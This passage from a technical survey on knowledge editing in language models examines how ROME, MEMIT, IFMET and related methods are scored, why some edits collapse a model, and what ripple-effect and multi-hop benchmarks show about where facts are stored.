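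Supplying the answer tokens raises ROME's score here by only 1.8 points, but raises WISE's by 14.3. The effect is larger when an instruction comes before the question. ROME then scores 93.0% with the answer tokens supplied and 85.1% when the edited model has to generate its own, and MEMIT's score drops from 90.7% to 78.6%.

By far the largest drop comes from letting the model write past the length of the correct answer. The usual scoring cuts the output off at that length, and teacher forcing has the same effect because it fixes the length. Without the cutoff, the edited models often kept writing. One kept repeating "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen". Another, edited to answer "April 1st" when asked on what day April Fools' Day ends at noon, wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd".

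In the first failure, the model gives the new answer but keeps generating text, which is unsurprising because ROME's objective rewards only the tokens of the edit target. In the second, the model contradicts the new answer. The score does not separate the two, so the true rate at which ROME changed the fact probably lies between 47.8% and 95.4%.

Stricter scoring based on free generation also separated methods that the older scoring had rated as nearly equal. On CounterFact in Llama-2-7B-chat, four methods had success rates near the maximum under the older scoring, between 99.6% and 99.9%. Under the stricter scoring, ROME had 83.6%, MEMIT 79.7%, WISE 52.1% and GRACE, which stores edits in an external codebook, 1.3%.

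The new scoring is sometimes more lenient. In Llama-3-8B, it raised ROME's success rate on CounterFact paraphrases from 42.2% to 49.1%. The two procedures therefore differ in more than strictness, and a fixed discount would not reliably convert one score into the other.

### Top-1 accuracy and pairwise comparison

A simpler way to make CounterFact scoring stricter is to apply the zsRE rule, top-1 accuracy, which requires the edit target to be the model's most probable answer. For single-token objects, an edit that passes this test also passes the pairwise comparison, but the reverse is not always true. Papers still use both rules on CounterFact. Liu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Regularized Sequential Model Editing on Hyperspheres*, chose top-1 accuracy to make the evaluation more rigorous. A few months later, in January 2026, *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential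 Knowledge Editing Collapse* used the pairwise rule.

The choice of metric greatly changes the score even for an unedited model. Llama-3-8B has a neighborhood score of 89.7 by pairwise comparison and 18.1 by top-1 accuracy before any edit. A low top-1 score does not always mean that a model lacks the fact, because the model can rank "French" above "English" as Montesquieu's native language while giving its highest probability to "the" or "a".

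The rules also lead to different impressions of a badly damaged model. After 10,000 MEMIT edits on CounterFact, Llama-3-8B had pairwise efficacy and paraphrase scores of 62.3 and 55.0. Chance alone would give 50, so these scores show less success than they seem to. In the same study, top-1 efficacy was 0.08 after 10,000 zsRE edits. Liu and colleagues made 15,000 CounterFact edits to the same model with MEMIT, and all three top-1 scores were zero.

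Comparing newer methods across papers is just as risky. Two papers each propose a filter that keeps edits away from the main directions of a weight matrix, and both add it to an existing method, AlphaEdit. One reports a paraphrase score of 90.1 after 10,000 edits, and the other reports 32.1 after 15,000. These scores do not show which filter is better, because the papers use different scoring rules and different numbers of edits.

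Top-1 accuracy also has a limited range, and a score near its minimum can hide differences, as can a score near its maximum. The unedited neighborhood score is 18.1, so no edit can lower it by more than 18.1 points. Liu and colleagues' method lowered it to 5.0, a drop of only 13 points but nearly three-quarters of the starting score.

### Single edits that collapse a model

An edit can also damage abilities that have nothing to do with the edited fact. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, looked for such damage by making one CounterFact edit at a time and measuring the edited model's perplexity on ordinary English sentences:

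perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ_i log p(x_i | x_1, …, x_(i−1)) )

Here x_i is the i-th of N tokens. Yang and colleagues considered a model collapsed if an edit raised its perplexity above 1,000, and they found such edits in all three models they tested with ROME.

| Model | Collapses among 21,919 facts | Perplexity before editing | Highest perplexity after one edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 77 | 68 | 179,838 |
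| GPT-J | 85 | 50 | 184,391 |
| Llama-2-7B | 21 | 37 | 7,751 |

The GPT-J model with the highest perplexity had lost its general abilities. Its accuracy on PIQA, a two-choice test of physical common sense, fell from 75.4% to 51.9%, close to chance. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, its accuracy fell from 61.4% to zero.

Fluency, the generation entropy metric from 2022, can fail to reveal this kind of collapse. One edit to GPT-2 XL changed the manufacturer of Motion, an Apple product, to Microsoft. Perplexity rose to 6,275 and PIQA accuracy fell to 54.6%, but fluency was still 612. Another edit, which changed Vanderbilt University's location to Toronto, did not collapse the model and left it with a perplexity of 68 and a fluency of 643. The difference between 612 and 643 would be hard to interpret without knowing which model had collapsed, since fluency ranged from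 587 to 624 across the methods in the 2022 comparison.

Two other scores were misleadingly higher for the collapsed model than for the healthy one. The collapsed model had a perfect result on an unrelated question and a consistency score of 69, while the healthy model failed its unrelated question and had a consistency score of 44.

Long series of edits can produce the same pattern. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, 15,000 edits with a method called PRUNE left Llama-3-8B with a fluency of 619, close to the unedited model's 635, and more than doubled its consistency score. But only 1.2% of the edits succeeded by top-1 accuracy, and the neighborhood score was 0.6.

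Fluency does catch some collapses. *Rebuilding ROME* (Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli, 2024) studied "disabling edits", after which a model may repeat a single word endlessly, and identified them by low entropy together with unusually large weight changes.

These cases are so rare that averages hide them. When Gupta and colleagues made 5,000 separate edits to GPT-J with the original ROME code, the efficacy score was 99.92, so only four edits failed. At the rate that Yang and colleagues found, about 19 of those edits should have collapsed the model, so most of the collapsed models probably passed the efficacy test.

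### The cause of the collapse

Gupta and colleagues traced the disabling edits to a mismatch between ROME's published formula and its code. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) independently found the same error and explained why it matters for only a few facts in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*.

ROME's formula uses one key, k*, which the editor averages over several texts placed before the subject. The code used that average in some places and, in others, the key from the bare prompt with nothing before it. Calling the second key k_u, the change that the code made to the matrix was:

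Δ = (v* − Wk_u)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ( (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk_u )

For most facts the two keys are similar and the substitution does little harm. If they are very different, the denominator can be close to zero, which makes the update very large. In GPT-J, the denominator averaged 0.04 for edits that collapsed the model and 12.78 for normal edits. The numerator differed by less than a factor of two, so the collapsing updates were several hundred times larger.

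The keys differ most when the subject is a single token at the start of the prompt. The first token receives no information from other tokens, and its internal state in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J is unlike that of later tokens. Adding text before the subject removes the difference. Newer models such as Llama-3-8B largely avoid the problem because a special marker precedes every text, so the subject is never first. When Yang and colleagues removed the marker, these models collapsed too. The Llama-2 cases involved subjects that end in a period, such as "Clint Murchison, Jr.", and remain unexplained.

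Benz and colleagues reproduced the effect in 2026 with three edits. Editing the model to complete "China is located on the continent of" with "Antarctica" raised its perplexity 50-fold. The model did not collapse after an edit about Sri Lanka, whose name is longer than one token, or after one about Germany, whose name came later in the prompt.

The faulty update also shows how an edit can succeed while the model fails. The changed matrix maps k_u exactly to v*, just as the matrix from the published formula maps k* to v*. The layer therefore outputs the intended value at the subject token of the edit prompt, however large the change is. The damage comes from the change's effect on other keys.

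Using the averaged key throughout prevents the collapse. On a set of 50 sentences, the highest perplexity among the problem edits in GPT-J fell from 25,909 to 52, compared with 49 for the unedited model. The CounterFact scores hardly reflect this repair. Gupta and colleagues' corrected version raised the overall score from 89.3 to 92.2 in GPT-J, but in GPT-2 XL the original version, which sometimes destroys the model, scored slightly higher than the corrected one, at 89.4 against 89.2.

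Using the averaged key prevented the collapse, but the problem edits still mostly failed, with an efficacy of only 5.2% in GPT-2 XL and 30.6% in GPT-J. Efficacy rose to 100% in both models when Yang and colleagues put random text before the test prompts, so that the subject was no longer the first token. The subject's key is different when it is the first token, and the edits worked reliably only for the key it has after other text.

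The correction does not make long series of edits reliable by stricter standards either. After 5,000 successive edits with corrected ROME, GPT-J had an efficacy score of 97.9 by pairwise comparison. Yang and colleagues (2025) used a corrected version to make 1,000 successive CounterFact edits in three other models, and between 2.2% and 13.1% of the edits succeeded under free generation. The models differ, so the scoring method may not explain the whole gap.

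### What the stricter scores imply about location

Most of these experiments compare editing methods, each at a fixed layer or set of layers. They show that the older scores hid large differences between methods, but not that those differences depend on which layer is edited. In GPT-J, for example, ROME's usual layer lies inside the range that MEMIT edits, so the gap between them on CounterFact+ cannot come from editing different regions of the model. In GPT-2 XL, the usual settings for ROME and constrained fine-tuning differ in both layer and method, so comparing them cannot separate the two effects.

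The CounterFact+ results weaken the argument that ROME's success at layer 18 is evidence of storage while fine-tuning's success at layers 0 and 1 is not. That argument depends on only ROME's edits being both general and specific. On CounterFact+, ROME's neighborhood score in GPT-2 XL is 14, compared with 38 for constrained fine-tuning and 52 for the unedited model, so by this test ROME's edits are not specific either.

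The first-token cases also challenge the idea that a fact is one key-value pair in one matrix. The same subject can have two very different keys at the edited layer, depending on whether it opens the text. If the unedited model recalls a fact in both positions, the layer must store the fact under more than one key, or other parts of the model must supply it.

To test whether the hidden differences depend on which layer is edited, researchers would need to make the same edit at many layers and score each one with a stricter metric. Park and Jo did part of this in their sweeps of masked diffusion models by scoring generated text, but they edited a block of four layers at a time, which limits how precisely their results can identify a layer.

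Other researchers now choose layers separately for each fact. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *HiEdit*, object that existing methods for long series of edits change the same layers for every fact, although different facts may be stored in different places. They train one network to select layers for each edit and another to compute the weight changes. Editing only half of the candidate layers improved on RLEdit, the method they built on, by an average of 8.48%. The selecting network is trained on how well editing its chosen layers works compared with editing all the candidates, so its choices show where changes are useful. The gain could come partly from changing fewer weights.

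A sweep across layers with CounterFact+ could have the same problem as the essence score, which tended to favor edits to later layers. If those edits also had less influence on sentences about other subjects, later layers would score better regardless of where the model stored the fact. Researchers would therefore also need to report the edit's success at every layer.

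## Ripple-effect and multi-hop tests, and the layers they told apart

An edit that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome should also change the model's answers about which country the tower is in. Most of the scores described so far do not check for this, because they test only the edited fact and facts that should stay the same. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call the changes that follow logically from an edit its ripple effects. If a set of triples represents everything a model knows, the ripple effect of an edit is the set of triples that the model must add, change or remove to match the world after the edit.

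Papers use the term "ripple effect" differently. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2024) uses it to mean unwanted damage to other facts, which an ideal edit would avoid.

Ripple effects matter to claims about where a model stores a fact because the model may retrieve that fact in more than one way. Answering a question about a consequence of the edited fact can depend on layers that the model doesn't use to answer the edited prompt.

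### The RippleEdits criteria

Cohen and colleagues built RippleEdits, a benchmark with six criteria. In their running example, the edit adds Nicholas Carminowe to the siblings of the musician Prince.

| Criterion | Question after the edit | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Who are Nicholas Carminowe's siblings? | Now includes Prince |
| Compositionality I | What are the professions of Prince's siblings? | Now includes Carminowe's profession |
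| Compositionality II | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Now includes Carminowe, since Prince founded the label |
| Subject aliasing | Who are the siblings of Prince Roger Nelson? | Now includes Carminowe |
| Preservation | Who is a sibling of Prince other than Carminowe? | Still Tyka Nelson |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | Unchanged |

Relation specificity tests the edited subject's other properties, which CounterFact does not test. The two compositionality criteria differ in where the edited fact comes in the reasoning. In the first, the model has to use the edited fact and then look up something about Carminowe. In the second, it has to work out that the question is about Prince before using the edited fact.

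The edits come from Wikidata, a public database of triples. Cohen and colleagues used 2,000 recently added facts, 1,000 false facts about randomly chosen subjects and 1,000 false facts about popular ones, with an average of 19 to 27 test questions per edit.

A model can't carry a change over to facts it never knew, so "Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models" filters its questions separately for each model. It keeps a question only if the model gave the right original answers before the edit. For example, if an edit changes a person's mother, the paper asks about the person's new siblings only if the model could already name the new mother's children. For GPT-J, about a third of the questions about recent and random facts passed this filter, compared with 76% of those about popular subjects. The paper also drops every edit that failed on its own prompt, so the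 scores cover only edits that a basic efficacy test would count as successes.

ROME, MEMIT and MEND had average accuracies of only 38% to 66%, depending on the model and the set of facts. In GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 26.5% on logical generalization and just under 38% on relation specificity and on each kind of compositionality. Scores on subject aliasing were much higher, at least 86.8% in every setting. An alias question is close to a rewording of the edit, so these scores are consistent with the high paraphrase scores on CounterFact.

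The scoring was lenient. The model generated up to 20 tokens, and its answer counted as correct if it contained any accepted name for the right object.

### What in-context editing shows

Cohen and colleagues also left the weights unchanged and stated the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that". This in-context editing had the best results on the benchmark. Its average score over the three sets of facts was more than 10 points higher than ROME's in GPT-NeoX, a 20-billion-parameter model, and 29 points higher in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. On random facts in LLaMA, it scored 82.5%, compared with 48.7% for ROME.

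LLaMA could therefore work out many of the consequences when the new fact was in the prompt. This suggests that much of ROME's failure comes from how it writes the fact into the weights, rather than from any general inability of the model to reason about the fact. The comparison isn't exact, because each method's score covers only the edits that succeeded with that method.

If an edit left a copy of the old fact intact elsewhere in the model, we might expect the model to give the old answer. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 of ROME's failures in each of three models and found the old answer in only 20.5% to 27% of them. More often, the model gave a wrong or unrelated answer, or avoided the question with text such as "a mystery". Intact old copies therefore do not seem to be the main cause of failure on this benchmark overall.

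### Facts and rules from outside the model

RippleEdits takes its correct answers from Wikidata, which may not match the model's beliefs. Suppose an edit changes the university a person attended, and the question asks which city the person studied in. A model that places the university in the wrong city will fail even if it reasons correctly from the edit. In *ChainEdit*, Dong, Shen and colleagues (2025) identified this problem and made three corrected versions of the benchmark. One drops questions that need facts the model lacks, another replaces those facts with the model's own beliefs, and a third supplies the missing facts in the prompt.

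Some questions also have no single right answer. Dong and colleagues point out that if an edit makes two people siblings, either could take on the other's father. Cohen and colleagues' description of RippleEdits contains both readings. In their example, Prince's mother stays the same, but one of their rules for writing questions derives a person's mother from a sibling's mother, which would give Prince a new one.

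Dong and colleagues also tested whether a model could store the consequences of an edit if these were edited in directly. On the uncorrected benchmark, MEMIT changed the target fact in Llama-3-8B 99.8% of the time but scored only 18.6% on logical generalization. When they used logical rules to derive related facts and edited those too, the score rose to 58.7%. This shows that the weights can store more of the consequences than the original edit produced by itself.

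Three other editing methods, including fine-tuning and LoRA (which trains small matrices added to the model's weights), scored between 19% and 24% on logical generalization without the extra edits. Because such different methods all scored low, MEMIT's choice of layers is unlikely to have been the main reason it failed.

### The gradient-similarity account

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, proposed that an edit spreads to another fact when the two depend on similar weights, whether or not logic connects them. They measured this with the gradient, which records how much the probability of an answer would change if each weight changed slightly:

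GradSim(x, y) = cos( ∇_θ p(a_x | q_x), ∇_θ p(a_y | q_y) )

Here q_x and a_x are the question and answer for the original fact, q_y and a_y are those for a related fact, and θ is the model's weights. The cosine is 1 if the two gradients point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular.

Qin and colleagues used ROME and MEMIT to edit facts in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2 7B. They found that a related fact was more likely to change correctly if its gradient resembled that of the edited fact, with correlations as high as 0.85. They found no significant correlation on the criteria where facts should stay the same.

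The gradient-similarity account also covers failures that logic does not easily explain. After an edit that made Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, the models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The statement and its negation had very similar gradients, so the edit affected both. When asked which language DiCaprio speaks, the edited models tended to answer "Syria" instead of "Arabic", and the wrong answer had the higher gradient similarity. In a Chinese–English model, edits in one language carried over poorly to the other, and most gradient similarities between the two were close to zero.

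Qin and colleagues stress that they have shown correlation, not causation. The size of the correlation may also be misleading, because their data points form two clusters, which they attribute to successful and unsuccessful edits. A wide gap between two clusters can produce a high correlation even if similarity predicts little within either one.

The measure combines all of the weights, so it does not identify a particular layer. In a separate check, three wordings of one fact produced gradients whose size was distributed across LLaMA's 32 layers in much the same way. But gradients of equal size at a layer can involve different weights within it. Testing a layer-based explanation requires questions that use the same fact in different ways.

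### The gap between recalling an edit and using it

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark of multi-hop questions, which combine two to four facts. One question is where the employer of the creator of WALL-E, the animated film character, has its headquarters. Before editing, the answer is Emeryville, because Andrew Stanton created WALL-E and works for Pixar, which is based there. One edit makes James Watt the creator, and another moves Watt's employer, the University of Glasgow, to Beijing, so the answer should become Beijing.

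Zhong and colleagues removed any chain containing an unedited fact that GPT-J could not recall. They compared how often an edited model recalled the new facts with how often it answered the multi-hop question correctly. Each question came in three wordings, and the model got credit if it answered any of them correctly. The table gives the results for GPT-J in percent. In the last column, the model could write out its reasoning before answering. The unedited model is scored on the original answers.

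| Method | Edited facts recalled | Multi-hop accuracy | Multi-hop accuracy with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | n/a | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 46.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| MEND | 73.2 | 8.0 | 11.7 |
| ROME | 88.3 | 7.4 | 19.9 |
| MEMIT | 96.2 | 7.0 | 11.8 |

A model edited with MEMIT scored 23 points higher on recall of the edited facts than one edited with MEND, but it answered slightly fewer multi-hop questions correctly. Zhong and colleagues conclude that these methods hard-code new facts locally instead of integrating them with the model's existing knowledge.

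Written reasoning helped ROME considerably. One likely reason is that the reasoning names the intermediate subject. ROME's edit responds to the key that a subject's name produces, and a multi-hop question often leaves that name out.

### How a second step differs from a direct question

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) gave an explanation based on layers in *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing*. They compared two ways of asking GPT-J for the same fact. "The capital city of Spain is" names the subject, Spain. "The capital city of the country where Barcelona is located is" requires the model to work out the subject, which they call implicit.

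Converting the last token's state at each layer into word probabilities showed that, in two-hop prompts, the implicit subject was most prominent at layers 15 to 17 and the final answer at layers 21 to 24. With direct prompts, the subject had no comparable peak before the answer appeared.

They then altered the last token's state to suppress the implicit subject and measured how much the probability of the final answer fell. The drop was largest at layers 17 to 19, and suppressing an unrelated word had no noticeable effect. With direct prompts, suppressing the subject at the last token made almost no difference after the input layer.

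A similar experiment on the output of the MLP layers pointed to layers 17 to 21. That result is weaker because the researchers read the answer's probability from the altered layer's output instead of from the model's final prediction.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that GPT-J recalls a fact in shallow MLP layers, at the subject, when a prompt states the subject directly, and in deeper MLP layers, at the last token, when the fact is the second step of a question. Their own experiments support the claim about second steps, but the claim about direct prompts rests mainly on the 2022 tracing work.

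### The same edit in first and second position

If this account is right, a shallow edit should work when the edited fact comes first in a two-hop question and fail when it comes second. Zhang and colleagues tested this by using PMET, a method related to MEMIT, to edit layers 3 to 8 with direct prompts. For example, if the edit makes Hartford the capital of Spain, a question about the mayor of Spain's capital uses the edited fact first, and a question about the capital of the country that contains Barcelona uses it second.

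They drew about 300 two-hop questions of each kind from MQuAKE. The table gives accuracy in percent. The unedited model is again scored on the original answers.

| Model and format | Edited fact first | Edited fact second |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited, question | 50.62 | 41.72 |
| PMET, question | 64.29 | 2.93 |
| Unedited, sentence to complete | 20.31 | 18.63 |
| PMET, sentence to complete | 43.37 | 4.60 |

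Before editing, GPT-J was about equally accurate on the two kinds of question. After editing, its accuracy was 22 times higher when the edited fact came first, so the edit must have introduced the imbalance.

RippleEdits makes the same distinction but did not find the same gap. ROME's average in GPT-2 XL was 37.9% with the edited fact first (compositionality I) and 37.7% with it second (compositionality II). The model, method, filtering and scoring all differ, and ROME edits GPT-2 XL in its middle layers, so it isn't clear which difference explains this. The contrast does show that the figures of 64.29% and 2.93% come from a particular set of edits and don't hold for knowledge editing in general.

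### The ablation

Zhang and colleagues used their findings to design a method called IFMET, which makes two edits for each new fact. The first is an ordinary PMET edit, which uses a direct prompt and changes layers 3 to 8 at the last subject token. The second uses two-hop prompts and changes layers 16 to 20 at the last token of the prompt.

They then ran an ablation, changing one part of IFMET at a time. The table shows the results for GPT-J, with both scores as percentages. Efficacy is the pairwise score from 2022.

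| Version | Prompt for second edit | Layers for second edit | Efficacy | Multi-hop accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full IFMET | Two-hop | 16 to 20 | 99.56 | 28.38 |
| Direct prompt, deeper layers | Direct | 16 to 20 | 100.00 | 17.69 |
| Two-hop prompt, shallow layers | Two-hop | Shallow | 99.56 | 15.07 |
| PMET only | No second edit | No second edit | 88.21 | 15.94 |

The first three versions have nearly identical efficacy scores, whether the second edit goes into shallow or deeper layers. But in multi-hop accuracy, the full method scores almost twice as high as the version that uses the same two-hop prompts to edit shallow layers.

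However, these results do not isolate the effect of depth, because almost all of the full method's gain over PMET alone depends on combining deeper-layer editing with two-hop prompts. A second edit in deeper layers with a direct prompt raised multi-hop accuracy by 1.75 points, while two-hop prompts in shallow layers lowered it by 0.87 points. If prompt and depth acted independently, combining them would give about 16.8%, but the full method scored 28.38%.

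All the efficacy and multi-hop percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 458, so the test probably had 458 cases. If so, the full method answered 130 questions correctly and the version with direct prompts in deeper layers answered 81, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The two partial versions differ by only 12 questions, which could easily be due to chance.

The choice of token to edit also matters. When Zhang and colleagues kept the two-hop prompts and the deeper layers but moved the second edit away from the last token, multi-hop accuracy fell to 18.12%. Efficacy was 88.21%, the same as with no second edit.

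The pattern was similar in LLaMA-2 7B, where the full method scored 28.38%, compared with 19.43% for direct prompts in deeper layers, 15.28% for two-hop prompts in shallow layers, and 16.38% for PMET alone.

The interaction may occur because an edit works only when a later prompt produces a key similar to the one the editor used. In the shallow layers of a two-hop prompt, the last token's state does not yet clearly represent Spain, so a key taken there cannot identify the country. In a direct prompt, Spain never becomes prominent at the last token, so a deep key from that prompt may not match the key that a two-hop question produces. If so, the deeper layers are useful because the implicit subject is available there, and the ablation could give the same result whether or not those layers had stored Spain's capital.

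### Whether the prompts gave away the test

The two-hop prompts contain extra facts, some of which may also occur in the test. To write the prompts, Zhang and colleagues searched Wikidata for facts whose object is the subject of an edit in MQuAKE. For an edit about Spain, this could return the fact that Barcelona is in Spain. They kept only facts that the model could already recall and whose relations occur in MQuAKE, and used up to three facts per relation.

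This procedure does not exclude the first fact of a test question. The edit could therefore train the model to complete "The capital city of the country where Barcelona is located is" with "Hartford", and the same prompt could appear in the test as a question. Even when no prompt exactly matches a test question, the prompts and the test share the same relations.

Overlap alone would not explain the difference between layers, because the version that edited shallow layers also used two-hop prompts and gained nothing. But if deeper layers are better at memorizing specific prompts, overlap could exaggerate the benefit of editing them.

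A control in LLaMA-2 reduces the concern. When Zhang and colleagues used two-hop prompts generated by the model instead of prompts from Wikidata, multi-hop accuracy fell by only 1.5 points, to 26.86%. The generated prompts might still include some of the same well-known examples. To measure how much of the gain carries over to new questions, one could leave out every prompt that shares its first subject with a test question, and then every prompt that shares its first relation.

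### Where the deeper edit helped

Zhang and colleagues grouped 3,000 MQuAKE questions by whether the edited facts came mainly at the start, only in the middle, or mainly at the end of the chain. This breakdown gives a clearer idea of what the deeper edit changed. The table shows how often, in percent, GPT-J gave the new and old answers without writing out its reasoning.

| Position of edits | Answer | Unedited | PMET | IFMET |
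|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | New | 6.03 | 12.13 | 20.24 |
| Start | Old | 38.43 | 23.60 | 20.18 |
| Middle | New | 16.92 | 16.09 | 15.28 |
| Middle | Old | 35.90 | 35.66 | 34.32 |
| End | New | 7.00 | 6.52 | 33.38 |
| End | Old | 44.27 | 41.85 | 24.25 |

PMET had almost no effect when the edited fact was in the last hop of the question. The edited model gave the old answer nearly as often as before, and gave the new one no more often than the unedited model did by chance. This is good evidence that the shallow edit left another route to the old fact intact. IFMET changed many of these answers.

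Neither method had any visible effect in the middle group. This is a problem for the claim that IFMET updates the fact where the model uses it as an implicit step, because a fact in the middle of a chain is also an implicit step. The reason may be that the training prompts always end with the edited fact, so the edit trains the model to produce the new object as the final answer. A question with the edit in the middle requires the model to use the new object to find something else. With written reasoning, IFMET scored about 5 points higher than PMET in this group, but the model then spells out the intermediate steps instead of using them implicitly.

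### Failures that occur without any edit

Multi-hop questions are hard even for unedited models. GPT-J answered only 40.5% of the MQuAKE questions, although it could correctly answer a separate question about each fact in the chains. A low score after an edit might therefore reflect a weakness in combining facts that has little to do with the edit.

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, studied this weakness in six unedited models, using prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". They decoded the models' internal states into text to find out when each entity first appeared. When LLaMA-2 7B answered correctly, John Lennon appeared at the end of "Imagine" at layer 9 on average, and Yoko Ono appeared at the prompt's last token at about layer 16.

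Biran and colleagues suspected that a model sometimes identifies Lennon too late, when the remaining layers no longer hold the fact about Lennon's spouse. They took cases where the model answered a question about each fact correctly but failed the combined question, copied a state from a later layer back into an earlier one, and let the model continue from there. For 32% to 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the token, at least one such transfer produced the right answer. These figures are generous because a 32-layer model offers 496 pairs of layers to try, but they still suggest that some facts are easier to retrieve from early layers than from late ones.

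This general weakness can't explain the main results on editing, because accuracy on MQuAKE fell much further after the edits, and in the PMET experiment accuracy fell only when the edited fact came second. However, an editing method that left reasoning ability unchanged would score around 40% on MQuAKE, not 100%, so IFMET's 28.38% is closer to a realistic ceiling than it appears.

A different problem is that a model may have learned a shortcut, a direct link between the first and last entities in a chain that doesn't use the fact in between. *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models* (Ju, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that associates the next Olympic Games with Asia. If an edit changes the host country from Japan to France, the model may still answer "Asia" because its answer never depended on the country.

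Ju and colleagues found the first and last entities together in at least one Wikipedia paragraph for more than two-thirds of 3,000 MQuAKE chains. After editing, the model answered every single-fact question correctly but gave the old answer to at least one wording of the multi-hop question in 15% to 24% of cases, depending on the model and method. They attribute these failures to shortcuts.

The same pattern would appear if deeper layers still held the old fact, as Zhang and colleagues propose. Two findings suggest that shortcuts cause at least some of these failures. Entities in these chains appeared together more often in Wikipedia, especially when all three wordings returned the old answer. Ju and colleagues also switched off neurons that contributed to the multi-hop answer. Among chains whose entities often appear together, this reduced the failures for ROME from 32.1% to 25.4% in LLaMA-2,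 but only from 18.8% to 17.5% in GPT-J. Those neurons might have helped to recall the second fact instead of a shortcut, so the intervention doesn't establish that shortcuts caused the failures.

Biran and colleagues tried to remove shortcuts from their data. They dropped the Lennon question if the model answered "Yoko Ono" to "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is". Applying the same filter to the PMET experiment would show whether the 2.93% comes from shortcuts.

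A correct final answer can also result from faulty reasoning. *PokeMQA* (2023) therefore introduced hop-wise accuracy, which counts a question as solved only if every intermediate answer is right. The metric requires the model to write out its steps, so it cannot measure recall without written steps, which is what the IFMET experiments examine.

### Changing only the layer

Separating the effect of layer depth from the effect of the prompt requires making the same edit at several layers. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* did this with ROME in GPT-J, using direct prompts throughout. The researchers tested 240 two-hop questions in which the edited fact was the first hop and 359 in which it was the second. The efficacy column comes from 100 CounterFact records, and the other columns come from MQuAKE. All scores are percentages.

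| Layer edited | Efficacy | Edited fact first: direct question | Edited fact first: two-hop question | Edited fact second: direct question | Edited fact second: two-hop question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100.0 | 92.5 | 28.3 | 79.7 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 100.0 | 89.6 | 22.5 | 72.1 | 6.7 |
| 15 | 97.0 | 72.5 | 14.2 | 52.6 | 8.9 |
| 20 | 94.0 | 31.7 | 3.3 | 28.1 | 10.0 |

Moving the edit from layer 5 to layer 20 lowers efficacy by only 6 points. The same change cuts accuracy on two-hop questions by almost 90% when the edited fact comes first, but more than doubles it when the edited fact comes second. No single layer is best for both kinds of question. Because the method and prompts stay the same, this is better evidence that depth itself has an effect than the IFMET ablation is.

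Part of the decline has a simpler cause. Edits at later layers also do worse on direct questions that reword the edit. The average similarity between the keys that a subject produces in the original and reworded prompts fell from about 0.80 at layer 5 to 0.50 at layer 25. As the keys diverge, an edit tied to one is less likely to take effect for the other.

This makes the increase for second-position facts more striking. For these facts, the ratio of two-hop accuracy to accuracy on the direct question rises from 5% at layer 5 to 36% at layer 20. For first-position facts, it falls from 31% to 10%. The trends fit Biran and colleagues' finding that a model identifies the intermediate entity first and looks up its property later. An edit at layer 5 comes before the model has identified that entity, while an edit at layer 20 usually comes after.

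The gain is still small in absolute terms, about 22 more correct answers out of 359. The researchers tried to combine the advantages of early and late edits by writing the same fact into six layers from 5 to 20. Accuracy on questions where the edited fact comes second rose to 39.8%, but the CounterFact neighborhood score fell to 17.0, from 76.3 for an edit at layer 5 alone.

That drop suggests another explanation for the high score. When the edited fact comes second, the correct answer is the edit target, so a model that repeats the target too readily will do well. When the edited fact came first and the target was only an intermediate answer, the same six-layer edit often made the model give the target as its final answer. This happened in 56% of the cases where it would otherwise have answered correctly. The same bias could explain some of IFMET's gains on questions with edits at the end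 of the chain, and the lack of any gain on those with edits in the middle. IFMET lowered the neighborhood score much less, from 78.6 to 69.9, so its bias is probably weaker.

Matching control questions would help measure it. After changing Spain's capital to Hartford in the model, a researcher could ask for the capital of the country where Lyon is located. If the model answered "Hartford" to this question too, its correct answer about Barcelona would be weak evidence that it had used the new fact.

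The layers identified in one model may not carry over to others. *ACE* (2025) traces multi-hop failures to two groups of layers, "query" layers that activate the relevant knowledge and deeper "value" layers that hold it. In GPT-J, the query layers were mostly in the middle of the network. In Qwen3-8B, they were in the middle to deeper layers, close to the value layers and sometimes overlapping with them, and the positions of both groups varied with the subject area. Datta and colleagues similarly found that the best layer for portability varied by dataset.

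The order of the steps may also be less fixed than these experiments suggest. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) reports that entities from later steps are often easier to decode at the last token than those from earlier steps, even in shallow layers. It describes this as an intuition-like signal that helps the model select an answer. If a model can begin to favor the final answer before identifying the intermediate entity, an edit confined to deeper layers would leave that early signal in place.

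## Whether a successful edit is evidence for a location

Suppose an edit at layer 17 makes GPT-2 XL place the Space Needle in Paris, and the model keeps this answer when the question is reworded. Hase and colleagues list three things that such a result does not show: that facts with a stronger trace at layer 17 are easier to change there, that editing layer 17 was necessary (an edit at layer 5 might have had the same effect), and that layer 17 was the best place for the change.

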